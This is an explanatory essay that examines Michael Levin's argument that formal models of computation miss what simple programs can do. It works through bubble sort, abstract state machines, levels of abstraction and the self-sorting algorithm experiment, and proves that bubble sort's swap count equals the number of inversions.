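# Do formal models of computation tell the complete story of the systems they describe? The hidden-surprise argument

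## Algorithms, specifications and layers of description

A formal model of computation describes a process mathematically, listing the states it can be in and giving exact rules for moving from one state to the next. Engineers use such models to design chips and software, and some biologists apply them to cells. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in March 2025, Tufts University biologist Michael Levin argues that formal models of life, computers and materials do not fully describe what those things can do. He applies this claim even to very simple cases, including short algorithms. He contrasts it with a common view that machines do exactly what their programs specify, and that whoever built a machine and knows its parts therefore knows what it can do.

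### States, rules and runs

The dispute depends on a few concepts from computer science, which a small example can introduce. To sort the list 3, 1, 2 with a method called bubble sort, one goes through the list from left to right, compares each element with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. One repeats this from the start of the list until a pass requires no swaps.

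Given the list 3, 1, 2, the procedure first compares 3 and 1. They are in the wrong order, so it swaps them, giving 1, 3, 2. It then compares 3 and 2 and swaps them, giving 1, 2, 3. The list is now in order, but the procedure continues because the pass contained swaps. It halts after a second pass, in which nothing moves.

A state is a complete snapshot of a process at one moment, with everything in it that bears on what happens next. For bubble sort the list alone will not do. The snapshot must also include the position of the next comparison and a note of whether the current pass has contained a swap. The whole run then looks like this:

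| Step | List | Position | Swap in this pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 2 | first pair | no |
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | second pair | yes |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | end of list | yes |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | first pair | no |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | second pair | no |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | end of list | no |

The logician Yuri Gurevich, in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), defines an algorithm as having a set of states, some of them initial, and a map τ that takes each state to the next. A run is a sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, in which X₀ is an initial state and each Xᵢ₊₁ equals τ(Xᵢ). A process is deterministic if its rule, here the map τ, gives every state exactly one successor. Bubble sort is deterministic because each row of the table determines the row below it.

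The best-known formal model of computation is the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each cell, a head that stands over one cell at a time, and a control unit with a finite number of settings. At each step, the current setting and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and the next setting. Gurevich points out that people often say a Turing machine has finitely many states when they mean the settings of its control unit. A full state also includes the contents of the tape and the position of the head, so a machine usually has infinitely many states.

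Turing imagined a human clerk calculating by fixed rules, and he assumed that the clerk's situation determines the clerk's next move. Gurevich (2025) still follows that tradition in *Basic interactive algorithms*, where he treats an algorithm that flips a coin as a deterministic algorithm plus something outside it that does the flipping.

### One event, four descriptions

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions, independent of any programming language. A program is an algorithm written in a particular language so that a machine can carry it out. The line between the two is less sharp than textbooks suggest. Thomas Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In one version, each round divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. In another, each round finds the same remainder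 by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the division version, but the reverse is not true, because a program can find a remainder in other ways. One algorithm can therefore be a more detailed version of another, and programs are more detailed still.

A specification states what a program must achieve, but not how. For sorting, it has two clauses: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same elements as the input. Without the second clause, a program that returned 1, 1, 1 for every input would pass. The specification concerns only the first and last lists in the table above. It omits the intermediate lists, the number of steps and any mention of swaps. It also leaves open which of two equal elements should come first, whereas bubble sort keeps equal elements in their original order because it never swaps them.

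The algorithm restores the steps that the specification leaves out. It also deliberately omits how the numbers are stored, how a comparison is carried out and how long a step lasts. In *On Generic Computational Models*, Evgenia Falkovich (2014) observes of a sorting program taken from earlier work that it makes no difference whether an implementation writes its numbers as words, decimals or binary strings, so long as addition and comparison behave as they should.

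A processor, however, takes several steps to swap two numbers. Suppose the list is stored in memory at addresses 1000, 1004 and 1008. The first swap then goes roughly like this. The processor copies the number at 1000 into one register (a small store inside the processor) and the number at 1004 into another, and compares them. Because the first is larger, it writes the second register to address 1000 and then the first register to address 1004. Between those two writes, the memory holds 1, 1, 2, and the 3 is only in a register. Every run on this processor passes through this state, but no row of the table corresponds to it. The instructions, in turn, don't refer to a list or to sorting, and they would be the same if the numbers were prices or pixel values.

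A lower-level description covers the voltages in the memory chip. In two-digit binary, 3, 1, 2 is 11, 01, 10, and the chip holds each digit as a high or low voltage. The first swap gives 01, 11, 10, so the first of the six voltages falls from high to low and the third rises from low to high. An engineer with a voltmeter could record both changes without knowing that the voltages stood for numbers. Even this description leaves out a good deal, because it treats every voltage within a certain range as "high" and ignores differences inside the range.

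Computer scientists call such levels abstraction layers, because each hides details of the level below it. Someone who writes the sort in a high-level language does not need to know which registers the processor uses. In the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Nicola Angius, Giuseppe Primiero and Raymond Turner contrast two accounts of computational systems. The older account divides a system into software and hardware. The other arranges it as a hierarchy of levels, with hardware at the bottom and elements of the design further up.

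Each level is tied to the next by implementation. William Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, considers a chain in which an algorithm implements a mathematical function, a program implements the algorithm, and a process, meaning the program while it runs, implements the program. To implement something abstract, on his account, is to give it an interpretation in some medium. He uses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla that shows why interpretation matters. Two computers run the same short program for the greatest common divisor, one using base-10 numerals and the other base-13. Both receive the numerals 115 and 20. In base 10 the answer is 5. In base 13 the same numerals stand for the numbers that we write as 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The same manipulation of marks, ending in a 5, is correct on the first machine and wrong on the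 second. The steps alone don't determine which machine is which, so somebody has to specify what the marks stand for.

### Floridi's levels of abstraction

So far this report has used the word "level" informally. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines it exactly in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. In his definition, a typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables.

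His simplest illustration is a traffic light in Rome. One can describe it with a single observable, colour, whose possible values are red, amber and green. This leaves out the lamp's brightness, its height above the road and how long each colour has been showing. An engineer building the light would want a measure of wavelength instead of the three names. In Oxford the three names would not be enough even for a pedestrian, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. Whoever picks the observables decides what to ignore. Each of these descriptions suits a purpose, and none is the true one.

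Not every combination of values can occur. Four traffic lights at a crossing should never all be green, although a separate colour observable for each light allows that combination. Floridi therefore adds a condition that picks out the allowed combinations, and he calls this condition the behaviour of the system at that level. A system has behaviour in this sense only relative to a choice of observables.

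Floridi's chess example bears directly on determinism. One observer sees only the files of the board, the columns that run from one player to the other, and cannot tell the squares within a file apart. To this observer, a rook that moves along its file seems to stand still, and a bishop's move looks the same as a rook's sideways move. Captures seem to happen by chance, and the whole game looks nearly random. A second observer sees only the ranks, the rows that run across the board. Combining the two observers' records recovers the complete game.

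The sorting example shows a similar effect. When bubble sort runs on 1, 3, 2, the first step leaves the list unchanged, because 1 and 3 are already in order, and the second step changes it to 1, 2, 3. Someone who can see the list but not the position of the next comparison has seen the same list do two different things, and may conclude that chance is involved. The rule is deterministic, but each step depends on that position as well as on the list. Apparent randomness in a description may thus come from the choice of level alone.

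Floridi also requires anyone who uses several levels to specify how the observables of one relate to those of another. This is mostly easy for the sort, because the contents of addresses 1000, 1004 and 1008, read in order, are the list. But the correspondence holds only at certain moments. Halfway through a swap, when the memory contains 1, 1, 2, it matches no state of the algorithm, so a careful account of the implementation has to specify which moments count.

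### Gurevich's abstract state machines

Even if every description leaves things out, Gurevich argues that a description can be complete on its own terms, at least for a large class of algorithms. His is the strongest formal claim of this kind.

Gurevich started from a shortcoming of Turing machines. They capture which functions are computable, but an algorithm is more than the function it computes. Bubble sort and many other sorting methods all compute the same function. A Turing machine can reach the same output as any of them, but its head may have to move back and forth along the tape many times to reproduce one step of the original. Gurevich wanted a model that could match any algorithm step for step, at the algorithm's natural level of detail.

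The algorithms here are sequential: they run in a single thread and do a limited amount of work at each step. Gurevich reduces this idea to three postulates. The first is the one already given, that there are states, initial states and a map from each state to the next. The second is that a state is a structure in the logician's sense, a collection of elements with named functions and relations on them. The names stay fixed throughout a run, and replacing the elements with others that stand in the same relations makes no difference. The third is that the values of a finite list of expressions in the current state, with the list fixed in advance, determine everything that changes in the next step. A sorting algorithm satisfies this whether it sorts three numbers or a million, because it compares only two at a time. Gurevich recalls that the third postulate took him years to find.

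An abstract state machine is a very simple program made up of assignments ("give this location that value"), some with an if-condition. All the assignments that apply at a step take effect together, and the machine repeats this block until nothing is left to do. Gurevich's main theorem is that for every algorithm satisfying the three postulates, there is an abstract state machine with the same states, initial states and map τ.

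The proof shows why such a simple language is enough. Suppose a step involved an element that none of the listed expressions picks out. One could then replace that element with a new one without changing the value of any listed expression. By the third postulate, the step would still have to make the same change, involving an element that is no longer there, which is impossible. Each step can therefore involve only the finitely many elements that the expressions pick out. There are also only finitely many patterns in which the expressions can agree or differ in value, so the whole program can consist of one if-rule for each pattern, with all the rules side by side.

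The sorting program that Falkovich presents is a small abstract state machine. It compares the numbers at two markers, i and j, swaps them if the number at i is larger, and then moves j on by one. When j passes the end of the list, i moves up one place and j returns to the place just after i. On 3, 1, 2 the machine swaps 3 and 1, compares 1 with 2 without swapping them, and then swaps 3 and 2. Bubble sort makes the same two swaps. Both halves of a swap take effect together, so the list never passes through 1, 1, 2. On 3, 2, 1 both methods first produce 2, 3, 1, but bubble sort then produces 2, 1, 3 and the abstract state machine 1, 3, 2. The specification does not distinguish the two methods, but Gurevich's notion of equivalence does, even on 3, 1, 2, because the markers are part of the state.

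*The Sequential ASM Thesis*, an earlier dialogue by Gurevich (1999), distinguishes a theorem, which relates mathematical objects to one another, from a thesis, which relates a mathematical object to something outside mathematics. The theorem here is that every object satisfying the postulates has a matching machine. The claim that everything people would call a sequential algorithm satisfies the postulates is a thesis, and it rests on argument and experience. The experience is fairly broad, since researchers have written abstract state machines for languages as different as C and Prolog. Gurevich and Spielmann, in *Recursive Abstract State Machines*, report a complaint that the model handles recursion (where a procedure calls itself) badly, and they extend the model to meet it. Seiller makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that abstract state machines do not distinguish an algorithm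 from a program and come with no formal account of implementation. If he is right, the theorem describes each layer by itself, and some other theory is needed for the relation between layers, which the 1, 1, 2 moment showed to be delicate.

The theorem also depends on first choosing a level of description. Gurevich allows the level to be as low as assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, but it must be fixed, and the states must contain every detail that matters. If an omitted detail affects the run, he concludes that the level was wrong and that the detail belongs in the state. Falkovich gives the example of a variable's memory address. An algorithm cannot depend on it, and if a program does, a full description has to include how the machine allocates memory. This is sound advice for modellers, but it also means that no surprise from a lower level could count against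 the theorem, because it would only show that the modeller had chosen the wrong states.

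## The hidden-surprise argument and five meanings of "complete"

Levin's argument does not depend on a neglected lower level. He looks for surprises in programs whose states and rules are all in plain view, and he takes the surprises he finds as evidence that the theory of computation leaves something out. The argument has no settled name, and "the hidden-surprise argument" is a convenient one. Levin makes it piecemeal, in an experimental paper, in the Noema essay and in interviews. Assembled, it has four premises:

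1. The system is a short, deterministic program that people have studied for a long time. All of its code is visible, so no undiscovered mechanism can hide in it.
2. The system does things that no step of its code mentions.
3. People who knew the code did not expect those things.
4. If a formal model of a system were complete, the system would hold no such surprises for people who know the model.

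Levin concludes that the formal model is incomplete. He adds that models of richer systems must be even less complete, and that only experiments can establish what a system can do.

### Where the premises come from

The experiment behind the argument comes from Zhang, Goldstein and Levin's *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024). They adapted bubble sort and two other textbook methods so that the sorting rule ran separately for each number in a list. They found that a list could become less orderly for a while as the sort worked around a stuck number, and that numbers following the same rule clustered together during part of the run.

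Levin, a biologist, explains why he chose such plain material in a long interview of November 2025, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. When a living thing does something remarkable, a sceptic can always reply that it's due to some mechanism biologists haven't found yet. Zhang and his co-authors mention tadpoles with experimentally scrambled facial organs, which move to their normal places as the tadpoles turn into frogs. This might show that the tissue can solve problems, or that cells exchange a signal nobody has identified, and no experiment on a tadpole can exclude every unknown signal. A sceptic can't make the same reply about a few lines of code, where, as Levin puts it, "There was nowhere to hide." He wanted a deterministic system so that nobody could attribute the result to chance, and a familiar one because a discovery in sorting methods that programmers have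 studied for over sixty years would have the most shock value. He also wanted to find out whether such surprises require complexity at all, and he suspected that they don't.

Levin supports the second premise by describing what a programmer would have to add to produce the bunching on purpose. The added code would have to track the moves of each number's neighbour, identify the rule the neighbour was following, and then move the number next to one of its own kind. The program contains none of these steps. Levin also says of the detours around a stuck number that "there are no steps in the algorithm for doing that."

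The third premise concerns people's surprise. Zhang and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody had considered whether a sorting algorithm could make such detours, and they describe the bunching as extremely hard to predict. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post by vladiim, relays an objection from Brett Hall on the podcast TokCast. Hall argues that once each number acts on its own, the experimenters are studying a crowd of simple agents rather than the algorithm programmers have known for decades, and that researchers have known since at least 1970, when John Conway devised his Game of Life, that simple local rules can produce unexpected patterns. The objection weakens the first premise's claim to familiarity. It also makes the surprise in the third premise weaker evidence, since nobody had known this particular code for sixty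 years. It doesn't affect the claim to transparency, because the new rules are as short and as open to inspection as the old ones.

Levin never states the fourth premise outright, but he comes close in the interview. He says there that theories of algorithms and Turing machines are "good theories of the front-end interface" but "not complete theories of the whole thing". He thinks this incompleteness is why the behaviour of machines surprises people, so he treats surprise as a symptom of it. He makes the same link in the Noema essay, where he writes that all systems show "surprises and competencies that our formal models do not capture".

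An earlier paper doesn't rely on this link. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, define a machine as a device built on rational principles that let people predict its behaviour at chosen scales, "to some threshold of accuracy". A machine in this sense can surprise its makers even if their model of it is perfectly good, because the definition doesn't require total prediction. The paper lists results by Gödel and Turing, along with deterministic chaos, among the limits on predicting and controlling machines. Those limits concern what people can work out from a set of rules, and don't imply that the rules leave anything out.

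The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, because Levin concedes nearly everything else a critic might want. Zhang and colleagues write that "everything that happens is, in some way, a consequence of the rules being followed", and that one can explain the behaviour after seeing it. In the interview, Fridman remarks that some theoretical computer scientist listening surely thinks one could model the bunching exactly and prove that it must rise and fall. Levin fully agrees, saying that one can trace the behaviour through the algorithm and that the hardware does nothing it wasn't supposed to do. So if the model is incomplete, it can't be because the program departs from it.

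### Five things that "complete" can mean

A model is *complete about steps* if it determines each next state from the present one. The full description of bubble sort meets this standard, but a description that gives only the list does not. Gurevich's theorem is about this kind of completeness.

A model is *complete about consequences* if everything true of the modelled run follows from the rules and the input. For example, bubble sort always puts the largest number at the end of the list on its first pass. No instruction requires this, but once the comparison reaches the largest number, that number is larger than each neighbour it meets, so it moves right at every step until it reaches the end.

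If a deterministic model is complete about steps, it is also complete about consequences. The initial state X₀ fixes X₁, which fixes X₂, and so on, so the rules and the input allow exactly one run. Everything true of that run "follows" from the rules and the input, in the sense that it could not have been otherwise given them, whether or not anyone can find a proof.

A model is *complete for foresight* if anyone who knows the rules can tell what will happen without running them. Anyone who knows that bubble sort is a sorting method can immediately write down the final list it produces from 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. To find the list after the seventh comparison, the same person will probably go through all seven. Unlike the first two kinds of completeness, foresight therefore depends on the question and on who is answering it.

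A model is *complete about the physical system* if it covers everything the physical device or organism does. A laptop that runs bubble sort draws current and warms up slightly, and its memory holds 1, 1, 2 for an instant during a swap. The algorithm covers none of this. No algorithm is complete in this sense, and programmers don't want one to be, because the same algorithm has to run on many different machines.

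A model is *complete as explanation* if its own vocabulary is enough to state and explain every pattern worth knowing. Levin gives a good example in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, though he uses it to make a point about physics. Someone comes into a room and presents a beautiful mathematical proof. A physicist standing nearby gives a full account of the event: air particles moved from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear, tiny hairs in the ear bent, and electrical signals travelled to the brain. The account may include every physical event, but it has no terms for what mattered about the visit. Levin says one has to go to the mathematics department for that. This is the loosest of the five standards because which patterns are worth knowing depends on one's purpose.

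### A fact that nobody wrote into bubble sort

The bunching of like numbers is a complicated case for testing these distinctions. A simpler one is how many swaps ordinary bubble sort, with no stuck numbers and no mixture of rules, will make.

An inversion is a pair of elements in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. In its section *3.7 Summary analysis of basic sorting algorithms*, a university textbook on data structures gives the list B, C, X, D, E, which has two inversions because X comes before both D and E. The list 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 has six. The 4 comes before 2, 1 and 3, the 2 comes before 1, and the 5 comes before 1 and 3.

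Bubble sort puts this list in order with exactly six swaps:

| Swap | Numbers exchanged | List afterwards | Inversions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 and 1 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 and 3 | 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 3 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 and 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

The match is no accident. For every input, the number of swaps that bubble sort makes equals the number of inversions in the input.

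To prove this, suppose bubble sort swaps two neighbours, a and b, because a is larger and stands on the left. The pair was an inversion before the swap and is not one afterwards. Since a and b are adjacent, any third element c stands either to the left of both or to the right of both, and the swap doesn't change that. So c keeps its order relative to each of them. Pairs that contain neither a nor b don't move. Each swap therefore removes exactly one inversion and creates none. A sorted list has no inversions, so a list that starts with k inversions must go through exactly k swaps.

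The same reasoning shows that bubble sort always halts. Each swap reduces the number of inversions by one, and that number can't go below zero, so eventually a pass makes no swaps, and then every element is at least as large as the one before it.

With the theorem, we can count bubble sort's swaps without running it. If the input has n different elements in reverse order, every pair is an inversion, so the number of swaps is n(n−1)/2, or 4,950 for 100 elements. To find the average for a random order, we can match each list with its reversal. Any two elements are in the wrong order in exactly one of the two lists, so the lists together contain n(n−1)/2 inversions. The average is half of that, n(n−1)/4, or 2,475 for 100 elements. *2.7 The Cost of Exchange Sorting*, from the same group of teaching pages, gives the same formula.

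Bubble sort, which textbooks use as an example of a slow method, also sorts a list with as few swaps as any method that only swaps neighbours. Swapping two neighbours removes at most one inversion, and every swap in bubble sort removes one. Bubble sort makes many unnecessary comparisons but no unnecessary swaps, even though nobody wrote an instruction to minimise them.

The proof also does not depend on the order of the swaps, only on each one exchanging two neighbours that are in the wrong order. It therefore covers two of the self-sorting methods that Zhang and colleagues built, their versions of bubble sort and insertion sort, in which numbers swap only with their immediate neighbours. Over 100 runs with 100 numbers each, the bubble version averaged 2,448.8 swaps and the insertion version 2,482.8. Lists in which some numbers followed one rule and some the other averaged 2,476.02. All three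 averages are close to 2,475, and differences of this size are normal over a hundred random lists. Their version of selection sort averaged only 1,095.5 swaps, because numbers that are far apart can trade places and one such swap can remove many inversions.

The experimenters also compared the bubble and insertion versions with the conventional algorithms and found no statistically significant difference in the number of swaps. The theorem implies the stronger result that all of these methods make exactly the same number of swaps on any given list, so any difference in the averages must have come from the particular lists each method received.

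### Testing the premises

The swap count fits Levin's description of a hidden surprise rather well. Bubble sort's instructions include no counter and don't refer to pairs of elements that are far apart. When it compares the 4 and the 2 at the start of the example, it doesn't use the 3 at the far end, although the 4 and the 3 form one of the six inversions. Someone could use the program for years without noticing the rule, but the rule isn't obscure. *Problems about swapping adjacent elements*, a tutorial for programming contests, opens with a closely related exercise, finding the least number of neighbour swaps that will sort a list, and calls it a simple problem.

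If the fourth premise were true without qualification, this fact would show that the formal model of bubble sort is incomplete. Whether it does so depends on the sense of the word:

| Complete in which sense? | Does the swap theorem expose a gap in the model? | Would a model complete in this sense rule out surprises? |
|---|---|---|
| About steps | No: each swap follows from the state before it | No |
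| About consequences | No: the proof uses only the rules and the input | No |
| For foresight | Yes, for anyone who has not found the proof | Yes, by definition |
| About the physical system | No: the theorem is about the list, whatever device holds it | No |
| As explanation | Only if "inversion" counts as a foreign term | Only in part |

The fourth premise is clearly true for foresight, since someone who could tell everything in advance would never be surprised. But a person can gain foresight without any rule being added. Suppose a student doesn't know the theorem on Monday and learns the proof on Tuesday. On Monday the number of swaps was a surprise, and on Tuesday the student can predict it for any list. The code and its runs are the same on both days. The student had lacked a piece of reasoning about the rules.

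It is less clear whether the model is complete in the sense of explanation. The word "inversion" does not occur in the program, so a strict reader could say that the model's vocabulary lacks the terms to express the theorem. Yet one can define an inversion with two notions that the program already uses, position in the list and "larger than". A more generous reader would count every term that can be defined this way as part of the vocabulary, and would then find no gap. The choice between these readings also matters for Levin's examples. "Two neighbours that follow the same rule" is just as easy to define from the ingredients of his program. "Delayed gratification", his name for the detours around a stuck number, is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues define it as a ratio between gains and losses in the orderliness of the list, which the generous reader would accept, but the name comes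 from psychology and suggests much more than the ratio does.

Surprises are still possible when the explanatory vocabulary is rich enough, because someone may have every word they need to state a pattern and never think to state it. Completeness as explanation would therefore rule out only the surprises caused by a missing concept.

The other premises use "complete" in different senses. The first is true only if the model is complete about steps. Levin picked sorting algorithms because nothing besides the visible rules could account for what they do, and this is true only if the rules fix every step. Otherwise, a sceptic could suspect a hidden mechanism, as with the tadpoles. So the argument can't show that the model is incomplete about steps without contradicting its first premise. Since the program is deterministic, the argument can't show that the model is incomplete about consequences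 either.

The surprises also do not come from the physical machine. The stuck numbers in the experiments were simulated, so even the "damage" was part of the program. A laptop does many things that are absent from a sorting algorithm, but Levin's case doesn't depend on any of them.

The second premise, that no step of the code mentions the behaviour, is about what people have written down, so how much it proves depends on who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues describe bubble sort in six numbered steps, and the fifth is that each pass brings the largest unsorted element to its correct position at the end. This step is a consequence of the others rather than an instruction, and a program without it would run the same way. Someone reading that list would say that the algorithm mentions the behaviour, while someone reading only the code would say that it doesn't, though the process is the same.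 Adding the theorem about inversions as a seventh step would have equally little effect.

Levin puts the second premise another way in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He says that the program, while following its algorithm, does things that are "neither prescribed nor forbidden by the algorithm", and he speaks of a free space between chance and necessity. This is true of the specification, which leaves the intermediate lists open and so neither requires nor rules out bunching in them, and of each instruction taken alone. But it isn't true of the algorithm together with its input, because once the input and the order in which the numbers act are fixed, a deterministic rule either produces the bunching or excludes it.

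Finally, the third premise is only about foresight. The surprise of people who knew the code is a fact about those people. Such surprise is common, and Turing remarked in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. The conclusion follows from this premise only if "complete" in the fourth premise means "complete for foresight", and in that case the argument shows only that the model does not give foresight.

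### A modest conclusion and a strong one

That result is useful because it contradicts the belief Levin set out to attack, that builders know what their machines can do. Zhang and colleagues put the lesson modestly, calling for experiments even on systems whose simplicity "can lull us into a false sense that we understand their capabilities". On this view, one should test what a system does rather than assume it, however short the code. This holds even if the rules leave nothing out.

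The modest conclusion needs correcting because a proof is sometimes better than an experiment, although the Noema essay says that capabilities "must be determined by experiment". A hundred runs can suggest that bubble sort makes about 2,475 swaps on a random list of 100 numbers, but it takes a proof to show that the number of swaps equals the number of inversions on every list. Experiments can also reveal patterns nobody has thought of proving, but somebody still has to choose what to measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bunching was the only emergent behaviour of its kind they looked at, and that their arrays might be doing other interesting things they did not know to test for.

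Levin's step from simple systems to richer ones also depends on what "complete" means. He tells Fridman he would find it very surprising if bubble sort and living things had such abilities and nothing in between did. In his essay he shows a drawing of a Turing machine captioned in French "this is not a Turing machine", after René Magritte's painting of a pipe, and asks how much less a representation could encompass "dynamic creations, living and otherwise". The step is plausible as a point about foresight, because larger programs usually have more interacting parts and their runs are harder to think through. But a program that consists of a million stored questions and their answers is far longer than bubble sort and holds hardly any surprises. And if "complete" means covering every step, a formal model can be as complete for a large deterministic program as for a small one. Levin's evidence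 for the generalisation was limited at the time of the interview. His group had looked at about five other systems, which he called "a small N".

The strong conclusion is that something besides the rules and the input contributes to what a program does. Levin holds that simple algorithms benefit from patterns their programmers did not make, which belong to an ordered space of mathematical truths that he calls Platonic. This is compatible with the program obeying its rules at every step, because he doesn't claim that the patterns interfere with the rules. But surprise alone doesn't support this view, since the swap count also surprises people and the rules and the input fully explain it. Support would require either a run that changes while the code, the input and the order of the moves stay the same, or a reason to think that truths such as the inversion theorem contribute something to a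 run beyond what already follows from the rules. Levin's remark that the hardware does nothing unexpected rules out the first for the sorting experiment, so his case there has to rest on the second.

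## The sorting experiment and what it shows

Levin's strong conclusion holds only if something in the sorting runs isn't explained by the rules, the input and the order of the moves. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin first released the experiment as a preprint, and the figures discussed here come from that version. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* lists the paper under 2024. Many of its results follow from the stated rules by short calculations, which the paper doesn't include but readers can do using the rules and figures it gives.

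### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues call each number in the list a cell, because the list stands for a row of organs or tissues that must end up in the right order along a body. In their "cell-view" versions of the sorting methods, every cell runs its own copy of a rule.

Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, and with its right neighbour if it is larger. Under the insertion rule, a number moves only to the left, one place at a time, and only when everything to its left is already in order. The selection rule gives each number a target position, at first the leftmost place. If the number is smaller than the one at its target, the two swap, however far apart they are. Otherwise, the target moves one place to the right.

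Suppose the list is 3, 1, 2 under the selection rule, and the 2 acts first. Its target is the first place, which holds the 3, so the 2 and the 3 swap and the list becomes 2, 1, 3. Then the 1 acts. Its target is also the first place, so it swaps with the 2, which loses the place it had just reached, and the list becomes 1, 2, 3.

The experimenters ran each kind of experiment 100 times, starting each run with 100 numbers in random order. When no numbers were stuck, all three versions sorted the list completely. Bubble and insertion, alone or mixed, made about as many swaps as the inversion theorem requires. A textbook selection sort needs at most 99 swaps for 100 numbers, because each swap puts a number in its final place. The self-sorting version averaged 1,095.5 because smaller numbers kept displacing larger ones. When the experimenters counted comparisons as well as swaps, textbook bubble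 and insertion took 1.5 and 2.03 times as many steps as the self-sorting versions, while self-sorting selection took 1.17 times as many as textbook selection.

They also report that a list mixing two rules takes roughly the average of the swaps each rule needs separately. This holds for bubble and selection, where the mixture took 1,740.9 swaps and the average is 1,772. It holds less well for insertion and selection, where the mixture took 1,534.8 swaps, about 250 fewer than the average.

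### Walls and idle numbers

The experimenters then made one, two or three of the numbers defective. A "movable" stuck number never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An "immovable" one takes part in no swaps at all. When a run had finished, they counted the adjacent errors, meaning the places where a number has a smaller one directly to its right. The averages for two of the rules were:

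| Stuck numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

In every case the self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the textbook ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they tolerate faults better.

The figures for bubble with immovable numbers are easy to derive. A number that swaps only with its neighbours can't get past an immovable one, which therefore acts as a wall. The numbers on each side sort themselves separately, leaving at most two errors, one on each side of the wall. There is an error on the left unless the immovable number is larger than all k numbers to its left, and the chance that it is larger is 1/(k + 1). The same reasoning applies on the right. Averaged over all 100 possible positions of the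 wall, the expected number of errors is 1.90, compared with 1.91 in the experiment. For two and three walls, the calculation gives 3.67 and 5.35, compared with 3.72 and 5.37 in the experiment.

So the bubble version doesn't move numbers past an immovable one. The disorder it leaves is just what one would expect if no number ever crossed. Selection does better because its numbers can swap places across the immovable number. The movable numbers can then line up in order around it, which usually leaves one error for each number stuck in the wrong place. The last column of the table fits this.

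With movable stuck numbers, the bubble rule is robust because either member of a wrongly ordered pair can start the swap, so the pair stays wrong only if both are stuck. One stuck number should therefore leave no errors, and it left none. Two can leave at most one error and three at most two, yet the reported average for three is 2.64. Perhaps the program contains a detail that the published rules omit, or some runs stopped before the list had settled, or the figure is a mistake. The code is public, so someone could check. Until then, the discrepancy is slightly awkward for the argument, whose first premise is that everything about the program is in plain view.

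Zhang and colleagues find the robustness striking because the rules contain no step for checking whether a swap succeeded. They call the rules "purely open-loop with no feedback". Levin makes the same point to the neuropsychologist Mark Solms in *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. But the rules do contain a modest kind of feedback. At a number's next turn, its rule compares it again with the neighbours it actually has, so if a swap failed, the comparison detects that the wrong pair is still in place.

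### Delayed gratification and the choice of yardstick

Zhang and colleagues use "delayed gratification" to mean moving away from a goal for a while in order to get closer later. They say that their sorting algorithms can do this, and that a strategy that only ever reduces error can't. They contrast two magnets, which never move apart to get around a small piece of wood between them, with Romeo and Juliet, who find a way around whatever separates them. The comparison goes back to the psychologist William James, whose own example was iron filings kept from a magnet by a card.

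To measure backtracking, they track how many neighbouring numbers are in order and compare each loss of order with the gain that follows. In the self-sorting version of bubble sort, their index averaged 0.24 with no stuck numbers, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Anything that moves at random will sometimes move backwards, so they treat the rise for bubble and insertion sort as the important result, and argue that these methods backtrack more when more stuck numbers are in the way.

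About two thirds of the highest bubble figure, and more than nine tenths of the highest insertion figure, are already there when nothing is in the way. Four numbers are enough to show where such backward steps come from. Ordinary bubble sort deals with 3, 4, 1, 2 like this:

| Swap | List afterwards | Adjacent errors | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2 | 3 |
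| 4 and 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap increases the number of adjacent errors and the second reverses that increase, but every swap reduces the number of inversions, so by that measure the list keeps getting closer to the goal. The same is true of every run of bubble and insertion sort, with or without stuck numbers, because they only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each such swap removes exactly one inversion.

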